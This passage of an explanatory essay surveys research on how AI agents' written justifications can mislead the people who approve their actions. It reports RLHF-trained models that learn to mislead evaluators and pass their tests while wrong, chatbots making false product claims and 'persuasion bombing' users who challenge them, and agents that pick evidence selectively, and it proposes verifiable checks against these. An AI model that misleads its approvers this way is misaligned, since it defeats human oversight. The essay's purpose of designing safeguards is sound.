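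Approvers often judge different aspects of a request, and an organisation may show each of them only the evidence on their own aspect. The sender then sometimes does best by telling the strictest voter the whole truth. In one of Bardhi and Guo's examples, three voters each need about 97.5% confidence to approve. The sender never recommends a project to the strictest voter if it is bad on that voter's aspect. It does recommend 61% and 64% of the projects that are bad on the other two voters' aspects to those voters, who go along because they count on the strictest voter to stop bad projects. This pattern requires at least three voters whose interests are moderately correlated. An auditor who finds that the security officer's briefings are always accurate therefore can't conclude that the engineer's are too.

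### Selection without intent

Justifications can become misleading in this way even if nobody intends it. Suppose that software drafts five justifications for each request and submits the one that a scoring program rates most likely to win approval. Suppose also that each draft for a faulty request has a 10% chance of being misleading, independently of the others, and that misleading drafts always score higher than the rest. The chance that approvers receive a misleading justification for a faulty request is then 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. In the earlier example with three approvers and a shared justification, this would raise the joint miss rate from 7.5% to 30%, although the drafts are no worse than before.

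Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training language models, selects in this way on a large scale. People rate a model's outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict the ratings. Developers then train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly, which reinforces whatever raises the ratings, whether or not it is true.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on people, using small models that are now several generations old. In one task, a model answered a question about a long story and argued for its answer. Evaluators had three minutes to judge whether the answer was right and could consult the story. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and evaluators with programming experience had ten minutes to judge it and could run their own tests.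 For the story questions, the researchers tried a general reward model trained on people's preferences between chatbot answers and a specific one trained on judgments of such arguments.

After training, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, while the outputs were hardly more often correct. The evaluators' judgments became worse:

| Task | Judgments that were wrong | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
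|---|---|---|
| Story questions, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Story questions, specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column corresponds to an approver's miss rate. Based on the programming figures, the chance that three evaluators would all miss an error rises from 2.6% to 11%, even if they err independently. These evaluators probably did not err independently, because two people's ratings of the programs had a correlation of 0.63 with each other but only 0.49 with whether the program was correct. If correctness had been the only thing linking the ratings, their correlation would have been about 0.49 squared, or 0.24.

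Evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests, so less effort does not explain the decline. In training, the model had been rewarded for programs that passed the two simplest tests in the dataset. Afterward, its wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, which the model had never seen, whereas wrong programs from the untrained model typically failed the first. This resembles the case of an agent that predicts its approvers' checks, except that here the ability to pass them came from training and no one had sought it. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the model's wrong outputs misled people much less often.

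### Objections to the experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the training setup had made honesty nearly impossible in the story task. The software cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) to fewer than 500. In 86–88% of cases, the remaining text lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story, so it could reward arguments only for sounding right. ICLR, the machine-learning conference that had published the original paper, also published this criticism.

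Chandna and colleagues repeated the story-task training with the general reward, using a newer model and giving both it and the reward model the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original training had not improved it. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories short again, the model learned little, but its accuracy did not fall as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain on the other two setups. They found that the software had truncated about a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task, though they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect there.

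Another version of the criticism, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They defend cutting long inputs as common practice and say they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate evaluators who lack time to check a long document.

The criticism makes a convincing case that the size of the effect in the story task is little evidence about training in which the judge can see the source. But if an organisation trains an agent on the votes of approvers who read only the justification, those approvers are judges who read only the argument. The agent can usually see the primary record, though, so it could learn to be right, which the model in the experiment mostly could not. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in commercial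 systems trained on feedback from users. Approvers' votes on live requests are more like user feedback than like the ratings of paid annotators.

### Later experiments and a remedy

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a chatbot that helped simulated shoppers choose among three products. The chatbot had a full table of the products' features, which the shoppers could not see. Another language model played the shoppers and rated the advice. During training on ratings given right after the conversation, satisfaction rose steadily while the shoppers' actual benefit fell below zero, so the average shopper would have done better to buy nothing. In one case, the trained chatbot claimed that two products had the screen resolution the shopper needed, though neither did. Even an author with full information can therefore come to mislead its readers, at least when the readers are simulated.

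In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts for 20 simulated readers, then trained the models toward whichever of two versions most readers preferred. Harmful content such as misrepresentation and disinformation became more common in nine of ten comparisons, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Such content was mostly rare at first. In the largest relative increase, the share of posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%.

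El and Zou also showed people pairs of sales texts, and participants preferred the trained model's version 56.2% of the time. Misrepresentation in that model's pitches had risen only from 2.3% to 2.6%, so most of the added appeal must have come from something other than detected falsehoods. This is mildly reassuring about the risk of lies in an approval process, but less reassuring about the risk of slanted emphasis.

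Checking a model's internal activity for signs of deception has not worked well as a remedy. Wen and colleagues tried such a detector, which had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than guessing on their own model.

Liang and colleagues had more success when they delayed the rating until the judge had seen a simulated outcome of the purchase, such as whether the television has the required resolution. Satisfaction and actual benefit then rose together, and both also improved in a study with human users. The method works because the chatbot's wording cannot influence the outcome that the judge sees, even if the simulation is inaccurate, so raising false hopes does not improve the rating.

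In an approval process, the equivalent would be to reward the agent for how approved actions turn out and to keep the approvers' votes out of its training. Real outcomes are an incomplete guide because a refused request has none, and an account wrongly given access to a payment system may sit unused for months before anyone abuses it. Simulated outcomes could fill these gaps, but only for the kinds of harm the simulation can represent.

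## How far AI-written argument moves its readers

The harm an incentive to win approval can do depends on how far a skilful argument moves its readers. In the largest experiments on this question, an AI discusses politics with members of the public. That is very different from a finance manager reading a page about account permissions, but the experiments are good evidence of which features of a text change people's minds.

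### AI against champion debaters

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, report four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. They registered their plans before collecting data. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated the proposal again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. A persuader's effect is the difference in final agreement between the people who talked to that persuader and the control group.

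The AI moved opinion 8.2 points more than 132 randomly recruited laypeople did, and 5.6 points more than 87 of the best performers from a four-round persuasion tournament. The 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, had more help. They chose the ten proposals themselves, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more. Canvassers from a professional fundraising firm moved it 5.9 points less than the AI did.

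Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to the various groups of people. Switching from opposition to support is closer to an approver's decision than a shift in average agreement, which doesn't translate directly into changed votes. The fourth experiment measured an action by letting participants donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control conversation, canvassers raised 6.6 pence more per person and the AI raised 21.3 pence more.

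The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Hackenburg and colleagues invited 43 debaters back for eight hours with a coaching tool, which showed what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. After coaching, the debaters still trailed the AI by 4.1 points. When the researchers shortened the AI's replies to about 55 words and slowed them to about 92 seconds, its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

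Under this restriction, the AI made about 12 fact-checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. Participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, nearly twice as much as their ratings of how enjoyable the conversation was or how well the AI understood them. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. When the researchers considered the number of claims and the number of words together, claims were the better predictor of persuasion.

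The evidence that the number of claims drives persuasion is good but incomplete. The restriction changed length and speed at the same time, so either might have mattered more, and nobody randomly assigned the number of claims. Hackenburg and colleagues also leave open why more claims should persuade. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to contain the one argument that suits a particular reader. People might also take a long list as a sign of a strong case. That would be the most worrying explanation for approvals, because a long justification could then sway approvers who had barely read it.

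### More claims, less accuracy

The AI in those experiments used the strategy that had worked best in an earlier study by some of the same researchers. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models talk to 76,977 people about 707 political issues. They randomly assigned each conversation one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. Instructing the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average.

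The researchers call the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation its *information density*. When they compared strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Information density explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all the conditions they tested.

Many of the added claims were inaccurate. One version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, made accurate claims 78% of the time under the other strategies but only 62% when told to supply facts. In the combinations of model, training and strategy that the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, conversations averaged 22.1 claims, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in the average condition.

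Training for persuasion also reduced accuracy, though by less. Some versions of the open models drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one that a reward model rated most persuasive, much like the agent that submits the most promising of five justifications. This raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

The false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told a model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Inaccuracy looks more like a by-product of making many claims quickly. Readers hardly noticed the false claims. In the later experiments against debaters, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. An approver who relies on whether a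 justification sounds right should therefore expect little protection from false claims, and has to compare the justification with the primary record.

### Open and covert persuasion

A field experiment from November 2026 seems to point the other way. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question, while the single open conversation moved it by 21.

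Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users to sit through overt persuasion. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues more broadly that AI's persuasive power in studies has not carried over to the real world.

This is a strong objection to predictions about elections but a weaker one for approvals, because approvers, like the survey's respondents, have to read a one-sided case and decide immediately afterwards. The open conversation is therefore the better comparison, though the 21-point figure is weak evidence of how many approvers would change their vote on a permission change.

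When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations was no longer detectable. A voter has time to return to their earlier opinion before election day, but if an approver does so a month later, software has already carried out the request they approved.

### Asking the AI to defend its answer

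An approver who questions an AI agent about its justification may get more persuasion instead of a reconsidered answer, a study of consultants at Boston Consulting Group suggests. Walsh describes the study in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*. The consultants used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. When they challenged the model's suggestions, it typically defended its original conclusion, first with more statistics and supporting information. If they persisted, it apologised, flattered them and assured them of its effort, but kept its conclusion. Further questions brought a wider mix of claims to credibility, logical argument and appeals to rapport. The researchers call this behaviour "persuasion bombing".

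Published accounts of the study *GenAI as a Power Persuader* give different sample sizes. Walsh reports 72 consultants who tried to validate the model's output. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives 244, and Skills4Good AI's *Is AI Persuasion Bombing You?* adds that there were 132 validation attempts. Most likely, 244 consultants took part and 72 of them challenged the model, some more than once. If so, 72 is the relevant sample size for how the model responded to challenges.

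The study describes in detail how one model behaved, and it supports only modest conclusions. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may concede more readily or argue more skilfully. The researchers categorised the model's tactics in conversations where consultants chose whether to push back, so the results do not show how many consultants the tactics persuaded. Stephen Downes, who writes about educational technology, also doubts that the business case had a correct answer. If it had none, the model was not necessarily wrong to defend its recommendation.

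Even so, the researchers' advice to check facts outside the chat makes sense for approvals. If the security officer asks the agent whether the matching program owns the account, the reply comes from the same source as the claim. If all three approvers ask, they may get three differently worded replies and each feel they have investigated, though none has new evidence.

### From voters to approvers

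Approvers might be harder to persuade than the participants in the political experiments, because they read a document instead of conversing with its author, they judge a question that usually has a right answer, and many are experts.

AI-written argument seems to persuade people less in a document than in a conversation, but much of the effect remains, so approvers can't rely on the written format to protect them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion* compared conversations with a single 200-word message. Conversations were 41% more persuasive than the message with one model and 52% more persuasive with another. The message therefore had about two thirds to seven tenths of the effect of a conversation, or roughly 7 points. Argyle (2025) found an even smaller difference, with little evidence that interaction persuades much better than one generic message.

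AI-written argument can sway people even when a question has a right answer. In Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, participants chose between two virtual index funds, one strictly better than the other, and had everything they needed to choose correctly. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of correct choices by more than 20 percentage points, while one that promoted the worse fund lowered it by almost 30. Presenting the chatbot as a bank's, with the bank's interest disclosed, did not reduce its influence. This was an online experiment, though, and a finance manager would probably be better than the participants at comparing funds.

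In the political experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was only a little smaller among participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points). These figures compare AI with human persuaders, so they don't show how well knowledgeable people resist argument in general. The participants were also members of the public, so the result may not hold for professionals.

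Medicine offers better evidence about professionals. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

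| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists could see the primary record, the mammogram itself, and the suggestion came with no argument. If three very experienced radiologists had each rated a mammogram with a wrong suggestion, all three would have been wrong 16% of the time, even if their errors were otherwise independent. However, the experiment used an artificially high rate of wrong suggestions. Reading a mammogram also takes more judgment than finding out who owns an account, so an approver who opens the right file may have an easier task.

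How easily people can check an AI's output generally seems to affect how much it influences them. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. It also describes a simulated diagnostic study in which 223 healthcare professionals were significantly less accurate when given wrong AI recommendations than when working without AI.

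The effect of adding a written argument to a bare suggestion is harder to find in these medical studies. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) isolates it in decisions about tutoring. Participants saw AI suggestions with or without a written explanation, and with or without highlighting in the text they were judging. When the AI was wrong, the written explanation made them significantly more likely to be wrong too, while highlighting had no noticeable effect. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) summarises a field experiment by Lane and colleagues in which evaluators screening new ideas also complied more with AI recommendations that came with written rationales.

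Each of these studies resembles an approval process in some respects, but none has professionals reading an agent's written case for an action and deciding whether to allow it. The figures from the political studies can't be used to estimate a miss rate. But people were still open to considerable influence when the text was static, when the answer could be verified, or when they had expertise, so a designer has no grounds for assuming that approvers are immune.

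### Limits on length and speed

An organisation might try limiting the length of justifications, since the AI lost its advantage over coached debaters when it had to write briefly and slowly. But those debaters were very persuasive, and in the experiment the restricted AI still moved opinion by nearly 10 points. That was about 70% of what it achieved without restrictions, although it made only a third as many claims.

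A one-page justification may also fall within such a limit already. Participants read about 350 words from the restricted AI (about 55 words per reply over 6.4 turns) and about 1,900 from the unrestricted one. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) also found no advantage for AI at low volume. Its chatbots wrote a median of 281 words per conversation and did no better than 30-to-60-second campaign advertisements. A limit would therefore do most to restrain an agent that submits ten pages and would change little for one that submits half a page.

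The speed of a conversation has no obvious counterpart in a document, because approvers can read at their own pace if their workload allows it. The nearest equivalent would be to limit how many requests an agent may submit in an hour, which would leave approvers more time for each one.

The better argument for short justifications is that approvers can check a larger share of the claims. Suppose a request depends on one false claim, each approver has time to compare five claims with the primary record, and a comparison always exposes a false claim. If three approvers each pick five claims at random, the chance that all three miss the false one is (32/37)³, or 65%, when the justification contains 37 claims, and (7/12)³, or 20%, when it contains 12. If the approvers divide the claims among themselves, they can check all 12 but only 15 of the 37. Because the number of claims seems to matter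 more than the number of words, and an agent can pack many claims into a short text, limiting the number of claims directly would make sense.

This advantage depends on the justification containing one decisive falsehood. If every claim is equally likely to be false, a longer justification contains more errors, so an approver who checks five claims is as likely to find an error in the long version as in the short one.

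A length limit also has a drawback, because a shorter text leaves more out. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Omissions were harder to catch than errors, because the reviewer has to recognise that something is missing. Clinicians at least know what happened in the consultation, but the approvers of the payment-system request have no such memory, and a strict limit would give an agent an excuse for leaving out the contractor. An organisation could reduce this problem by requiring certain facts in every justification, such as the account's last known user, and limiting only the argument that follows.

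No published experiment appears to have tested whether limiting the length of an AI agent's justifications affects how people approve its actions. Until one does, a limit is a reasonable precaution whose effect is unknown. It would not prevent a short justification from including a false sentence, such as the claim that the matching program owns the account, which takes fewer than ten words.

Another option is to restrict what the AI may assert. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. Models allowed to lie could raise belief substantially as well as lower it. Telling a model to give only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting the conspiracy. Organisations can easily add such an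 instruction, but it can't correct an agent's unintentional errors or stop it from repeating claims in an attacker's support ticket. El and Zou's models also became more deceptive in training despite instructions to stay truthful.

Warning the reader can also help if the warning is specific. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested a card that, before a political conversation, told people the chatbot intended to persuade them and showed its exact instructions. The card reduced persuasion on all 60 issues in the study, while a plain label had little effect. An approval screen could show the agent's instructions in the same way, but if the agent learned during training to slant its justifications, those instructions would look neutral.

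## Deciding whether approvers should read the AI's rationale

An organisation could leave out the AI's argument, rather than shorten it or add a warning, and show approvers only the proposed action and the primary record. That would remove text that can mislead all the approvers at once, but it would also remove any help the text gives. A good rationale can tell an approver which of ten thousand log lines to read. The choice depends on whether a rationale makes people better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, or only makes them accept more recommendations of both kinds.

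*Overreliance* means accepting an AI's output when it is wrong. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a behaviour, distinct from the feeling of trust. An approver may distrust an agent and still approve its requests to save time. In an approval process, the miss rate measures overreliance directly.

### Early experiments on explanations

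Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, had crowd workers judge whether beer and book reviews were positive and answer logic questions from a law-school entrance exam. The AI advising them was about as accurate as they were. On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time on their own and 89% when they saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. When they also saw an explanation, they were right 88% of the time.

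That average combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The researchers had written a supporting argument for every possible answer to the logic questions, and arguments that can be written for any answer do little to help people choose between them. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on those reviews unaided, which may have taught them to discount its advice.

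Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, found a task where explanations did help. In five experiments, 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, and a simulated AI suggested one. Some saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw a route to it drawn through the maze. In small and medium mazes, the route did not change how often people accepted wrong suggestions. In the largest mazes it reduced this overreliance, because following a line takes much less effort than solving a maze of 50 by 50 squares. Routes that were easier to follow reduced it more, and so did higher pay for correct answers. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit.

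However, the design made errors easy to see, because whenever the simulated AI was wrong, its route ran through a wall. Approvers cannot count on errors being this visible when an agent's training has rewarded approval.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the reader verify the answer. Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from published studies by whether the explanation allowed this. In the five where it did, people working with the AI outperformed both the AI alone and people alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three the AI's recommendation and confidence were enough without any explanation. Fok and Weld sorted the results after they were known, so the clean split is weaker evidence than it looks.

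Their reasoning is still persuasive. Some answers are hard to find but easy to check, and an explanation helps if it lets the approver check the answer instead of having to find it. By this standard, it hardly matters whether the explanation faithfully describes how the AI reached its answer. Suppose the agent in the payment-system example truthfully reports that it matched the account to the program by name. That may help a developer fix the agent, but it doesn't show the finance manager who owns the account. An entry from the company's register of accounts does show who owns it, even if the agent never consulted the register.

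A reader who can't verify an answer has little to go on except how convincing the explanation sounds. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) reports that readers who relied on the explanation trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones (4.53 versus 4.59 out of 7).

### Which parts of a rationale help

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested the parts of a rationale separately. People judged whether single sentences written by Google's Gemini chatbot were accurate. The 1,918 sentences came from answers to real users, and trained fact-checkers had established which were correct. An AI assistant split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained what they implied and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence.

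The assistant alone was right on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for an average person without help. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and a majority vote of human raters did better. Jain and colleagues therefore proposed accepting the assistant's confident verdicts and sending the other sentences to people, and then asked what those people should see.

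The study compared ten groups of about 72 raters each. One group worked without help, eight saw different combinations of the assistant's search results, quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence, and the last saw an argument for each possible verdict. On the 280 difficult sentences, the only group significantly more accurate than the one without help saw the search results and selected quotations, without reasoning or a verdict. Its raters were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 67.3% for those without help.

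| What raters saw | Raters' accuracy when the assistant was right | Raters' accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% |

(The 45% is an estimate from the group's overall accuracy of 69.8%.)

The fuller rationale helped most when the assistant was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. Showing a verdict alone did no clear harm, but showing it with reasoning or a confidence score did. Search results without the selected quotations made no difference, so the assistant seems to have helped by finding the relevant passages.

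The harm occurred even though the screen repeatedly warned raters that the assistant could mislead them. Unlike in the maze experiments, a bonus equal to an hour's pay for reaching 80% accuracy did not stop raters who saw the reasoning and verdicts from following the assistant when it was wrong. The bonus did help people working alone, whose accuracy on the sentences the assistant had got wrong rose from 61.4% to 67.1%.

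In a later round with the same pool of raters, who were by then more experienced, those working without help were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%. On the difficult sentences, the quotations no longer helped, and the full output with its confidence score made raters significantly less accurate. Organisations with experienced approvers may therefore gain the least from showing them a rationale.

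Quotations may not work as well for approvals as they did in the experiment. The assistant there had learned from people demonstrating careful fact-checking, and software confirmed that every quotation matched its source word for word. An agent selecting log entries to support its own request could choose only accurate ones and still leave out the contractor. Submitting a request also amounts to a verdict in favor of approval, so even a screen that shows only quotations differs from the one that worked best in the experiment. It would be safer for a separate program to select the entries, following rules the agent cannot change.

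### The price of leaving out the reasoning

Removing the reasoning also has a drawback, because raters who saw it made better use of the assistant when the assistant was right. To estimate roughly how large this drawback is, suppose the accuracy rates in the table applied to 10,000 requests, 500 of them faulty, and approvers made their errors independently.

| Approvers and what they read | Sound requests approved (of 9,500) | Faulty requests approved (of 500) |
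|---|---|---|
| One, with reasoning | 8,170 | 275 |
| One, quotations only | 7,534 | 180 |
| Three who must all agree, with reasoning | 6,043 | 83 |
| Three who must all agree, quotations only | 4,737 | 23 |

With one approver, removing the AI's reasoning stops 95 more faulty requests but blocks 636 more sound ones. That is worthwhile if approving a faulty request is more than about seven times as harmful as refusing a sound one. With three approvers, the threshold rises to about 22 times, because each approver can block a sound request. Wrongly granting access to a payment system is probably harmful enough to meet that threshold, but wrongly allowing a folder to be renamed is not.

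These rates come from unusually difficult sentences, so approvers in practice should refuse far fewer sound requests. The assistant's errors also included calling accurate sentences inaccurate, which has no counterpart in an agent's request. But the example shows how an organisation could choose badly by looking at overall accuracy. A single approver decides 84% of the requests correctly with the reasoning and 79% with quotations only, even though the reasoning raises the miss rate from 36% to 55%. Overall accuracy rises despite the extra misses because sound requests are much more common.

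### How much a passed check is worth

If a rationale is useful for the checks it makes possible, a designer needs to know how many checks are enough. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, approach this through a branch of computer science in which a weak verifier tests the claims of a powerful prover. Classical theory assumes that the verifier never slips. Zhang and colleagues allow for human error by using two numbers:

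- *q* is the highest chance that a check passes a false claim when the person carries it out correctly.
- *c* is the lowest chance that the person does carry it out correctly, whatever the AI has replied.

A check is sure to expose a false claim only if the claim would fail that check and the person performs it correctly. This happens with probability at least c(1 − q), so a false claim passes with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q). This upper bound assumes the worst case, in which every botched check counts as a pass.

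Suppose an agent asks to change 100 permissions and claims that all of them comply with company policy, but one does not. An approver picks permissions at random, compares each with the policy, and judges correctly 90% of the time.

1. A random pick finds the bad permission one time in 100, so q is 0.99, and c is 0.9.
2. The false claim passes one check with a probability of up to 1 − 0.9 × 0.01, or 99.1%.
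3. It passes 20 checks with a probability of up to 0.991²⁰, or 83%.
4. Getting this below 5% takes 332 checks, more than three times the number of permissions, because random picks repeat themselves.

Zhang and colleagues get the same 332 for a conference schedule with 100 requirements. Going through the list once is much more efficient. It takes 100 checks and leaves a 10% chance of missing the bad permission, which is the approver's chance of slipping on that line. If a second approver also checks the whole list, the chance of missing it falls to 1%, provided their slips are independent. If the two divide the list, it stays at 10%.

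Random checks work much better when faults are common. If ten of the permissions were bad, 32 checks would meet the 5% target. Random checks are therefore a reasonable defence against careless work but a poor one against a single harmful entry, which may be all an attacker needs.

More checks also give a sound request more chances to fail. If any slip could lead to a refusal, the chance that a sound request passes 20 checks could be as low as 0.9²⁰, or 12%. Making each check easier improves both figures. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a reviewer with a fixed amount of effort can either verify a long calculation or make five small checks, each with a 50% chance of exposing an error. The long check always exposes an error if performed correctly, but the reviewer manages that only 93.8% of the time, so a false result could pass 6.2% of the time. The reviewer performs each small check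 correctly about 99% of the time, and the chance that a false result passes all five is at most 3.3%. These reliability figures are assumptions, though, and a somewhat easier long check would do about as well as the five small ones.

The value of q depends on who chooses the checks. In the schedule example, the organiser lists the requirements before the AI replies, so the reply can't change them. If the agent can choose which permissions the approver looks at, it can leave out the bad one, and the passed checks are then worthless, however many there are. Questions that only ask the AI to clarify something earn no credit in the model. The rationale can also affect c, because even an accurate reply may be presented in a way that makes the check harder to perform.

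Nobody has yet measured c for people reviewing an AI's claims in this way. Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which one language model questioned another about its answers, without prescribed checks. On difficult science questions, a small model acting as the questioner accepted 67% of the correct initial answers and 15% of the wrong ones unchanged. On a harder exam, it accepted 25% of the correct answers and 32% of the wrong ones. It may have done worse because it lacked the knowledge or tools to check the harder answers. An approver who questions an agent about an unfamiliar system could be in the same position.

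### When people reject the AI's judgment

People sometimes defer too little to AI. Ibrahim and colleagues describe *algorithm aversion*, in which people ignore accurate recommendations. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) found something similar in lie detection. Its 373 participants read short accounts of events such as operations and car accidents, each with a score from a fictitious AI lie detector, and gave their own score on the same 100-point scale.

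When the detector labeled an account a lie, participants rated it an average of 19 points more truthful than the detector did, but when it labeled an account true, they rated it only 5 points less truthful. The more confident the accusation, the further their ratings were from the detector's. Part of this pattern is built into the measure, because a confident accusation is near the end of the scale, so even the ratings of a participant who ignored the detector would be further from it.

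The loss of accuracy is harder to explain away. One version of the detector was right 89% of the time. Alone, it reached 0.90 on a measure of how well scores separate lies from truths, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. People using it reached 0.76.

In an approval process, the nearest equivalent of an accusation is a warning from a second AI that a request is faulty. Approvers who accepted the agent's case and dismissed the warning would make two errors, both leading to approval. They may be more willing than these participants to heed a warning, since refusing an AI agent's request is socially easier than calling someone a liar. The participants also saw only a score, with nothing they could check. A warning that cited the contractor's leaving date in the personnel file would give approvers something to verify.

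### Testing a justification sentence by sentence

A designer can apply the verification standard to each sentence of a justification by asking whether an approver can check it against the primary record, and at what cost. For the payment-system request, the answers might look like this, with rough guesses for the times:

| Sentence | How to check it | Time | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
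| The account belongs to the matching program. | Look it up in the register of accounts. | 1 minute | Show the register entry instead. |
| The program has been failing since Tuesday. | Read its error log. | 2 minutes | Keep it, with the log entries beside it. |
| It is failing because it lacks this permission. | Add the permission on a test system and run the program. | 1 hour | Have an engineer run the test before the request goes out. |
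| No smaller permission would be enough. | Test the smaller permissions. | Half a day | Remove it unless someone has run the tests. |
| The change is routine and low-risk. | No record could show that this is false. | – | Remove it. |

The maze experiments suggest comparing these times with the time an approver would need without the sentence. A sentence that directs the approver to one line in a long log saves a lot of work, but a paraphrase of a register entry already on the screen saves none and can introduce errors. Software should copy the entries directly from the record, because otherwise the approver would be checking the agent's sentence against the agent's own transcription.

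A sentence can pass the test and still be irrelevant to the request. The approver can confirm from the log that the program has been failing since Tuesday, but not who owns the account. The approver should therefore know what each failed check would mean for the request. The test also can't reveal omissions, so the organisation still has to require certain facts in every request.

If a sentence in the AI's rationale takes a long time to check, someone should decide how to handle it before the request reaches the approvers. Approvers with a long queue won't spend an hour on a test run, and each may assume that another has done it. If nobody has run the test, the screen should mark the sentence that depends on it as unchecked or leave it out.

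## Checking whether people who use the same AI make the same mistakes

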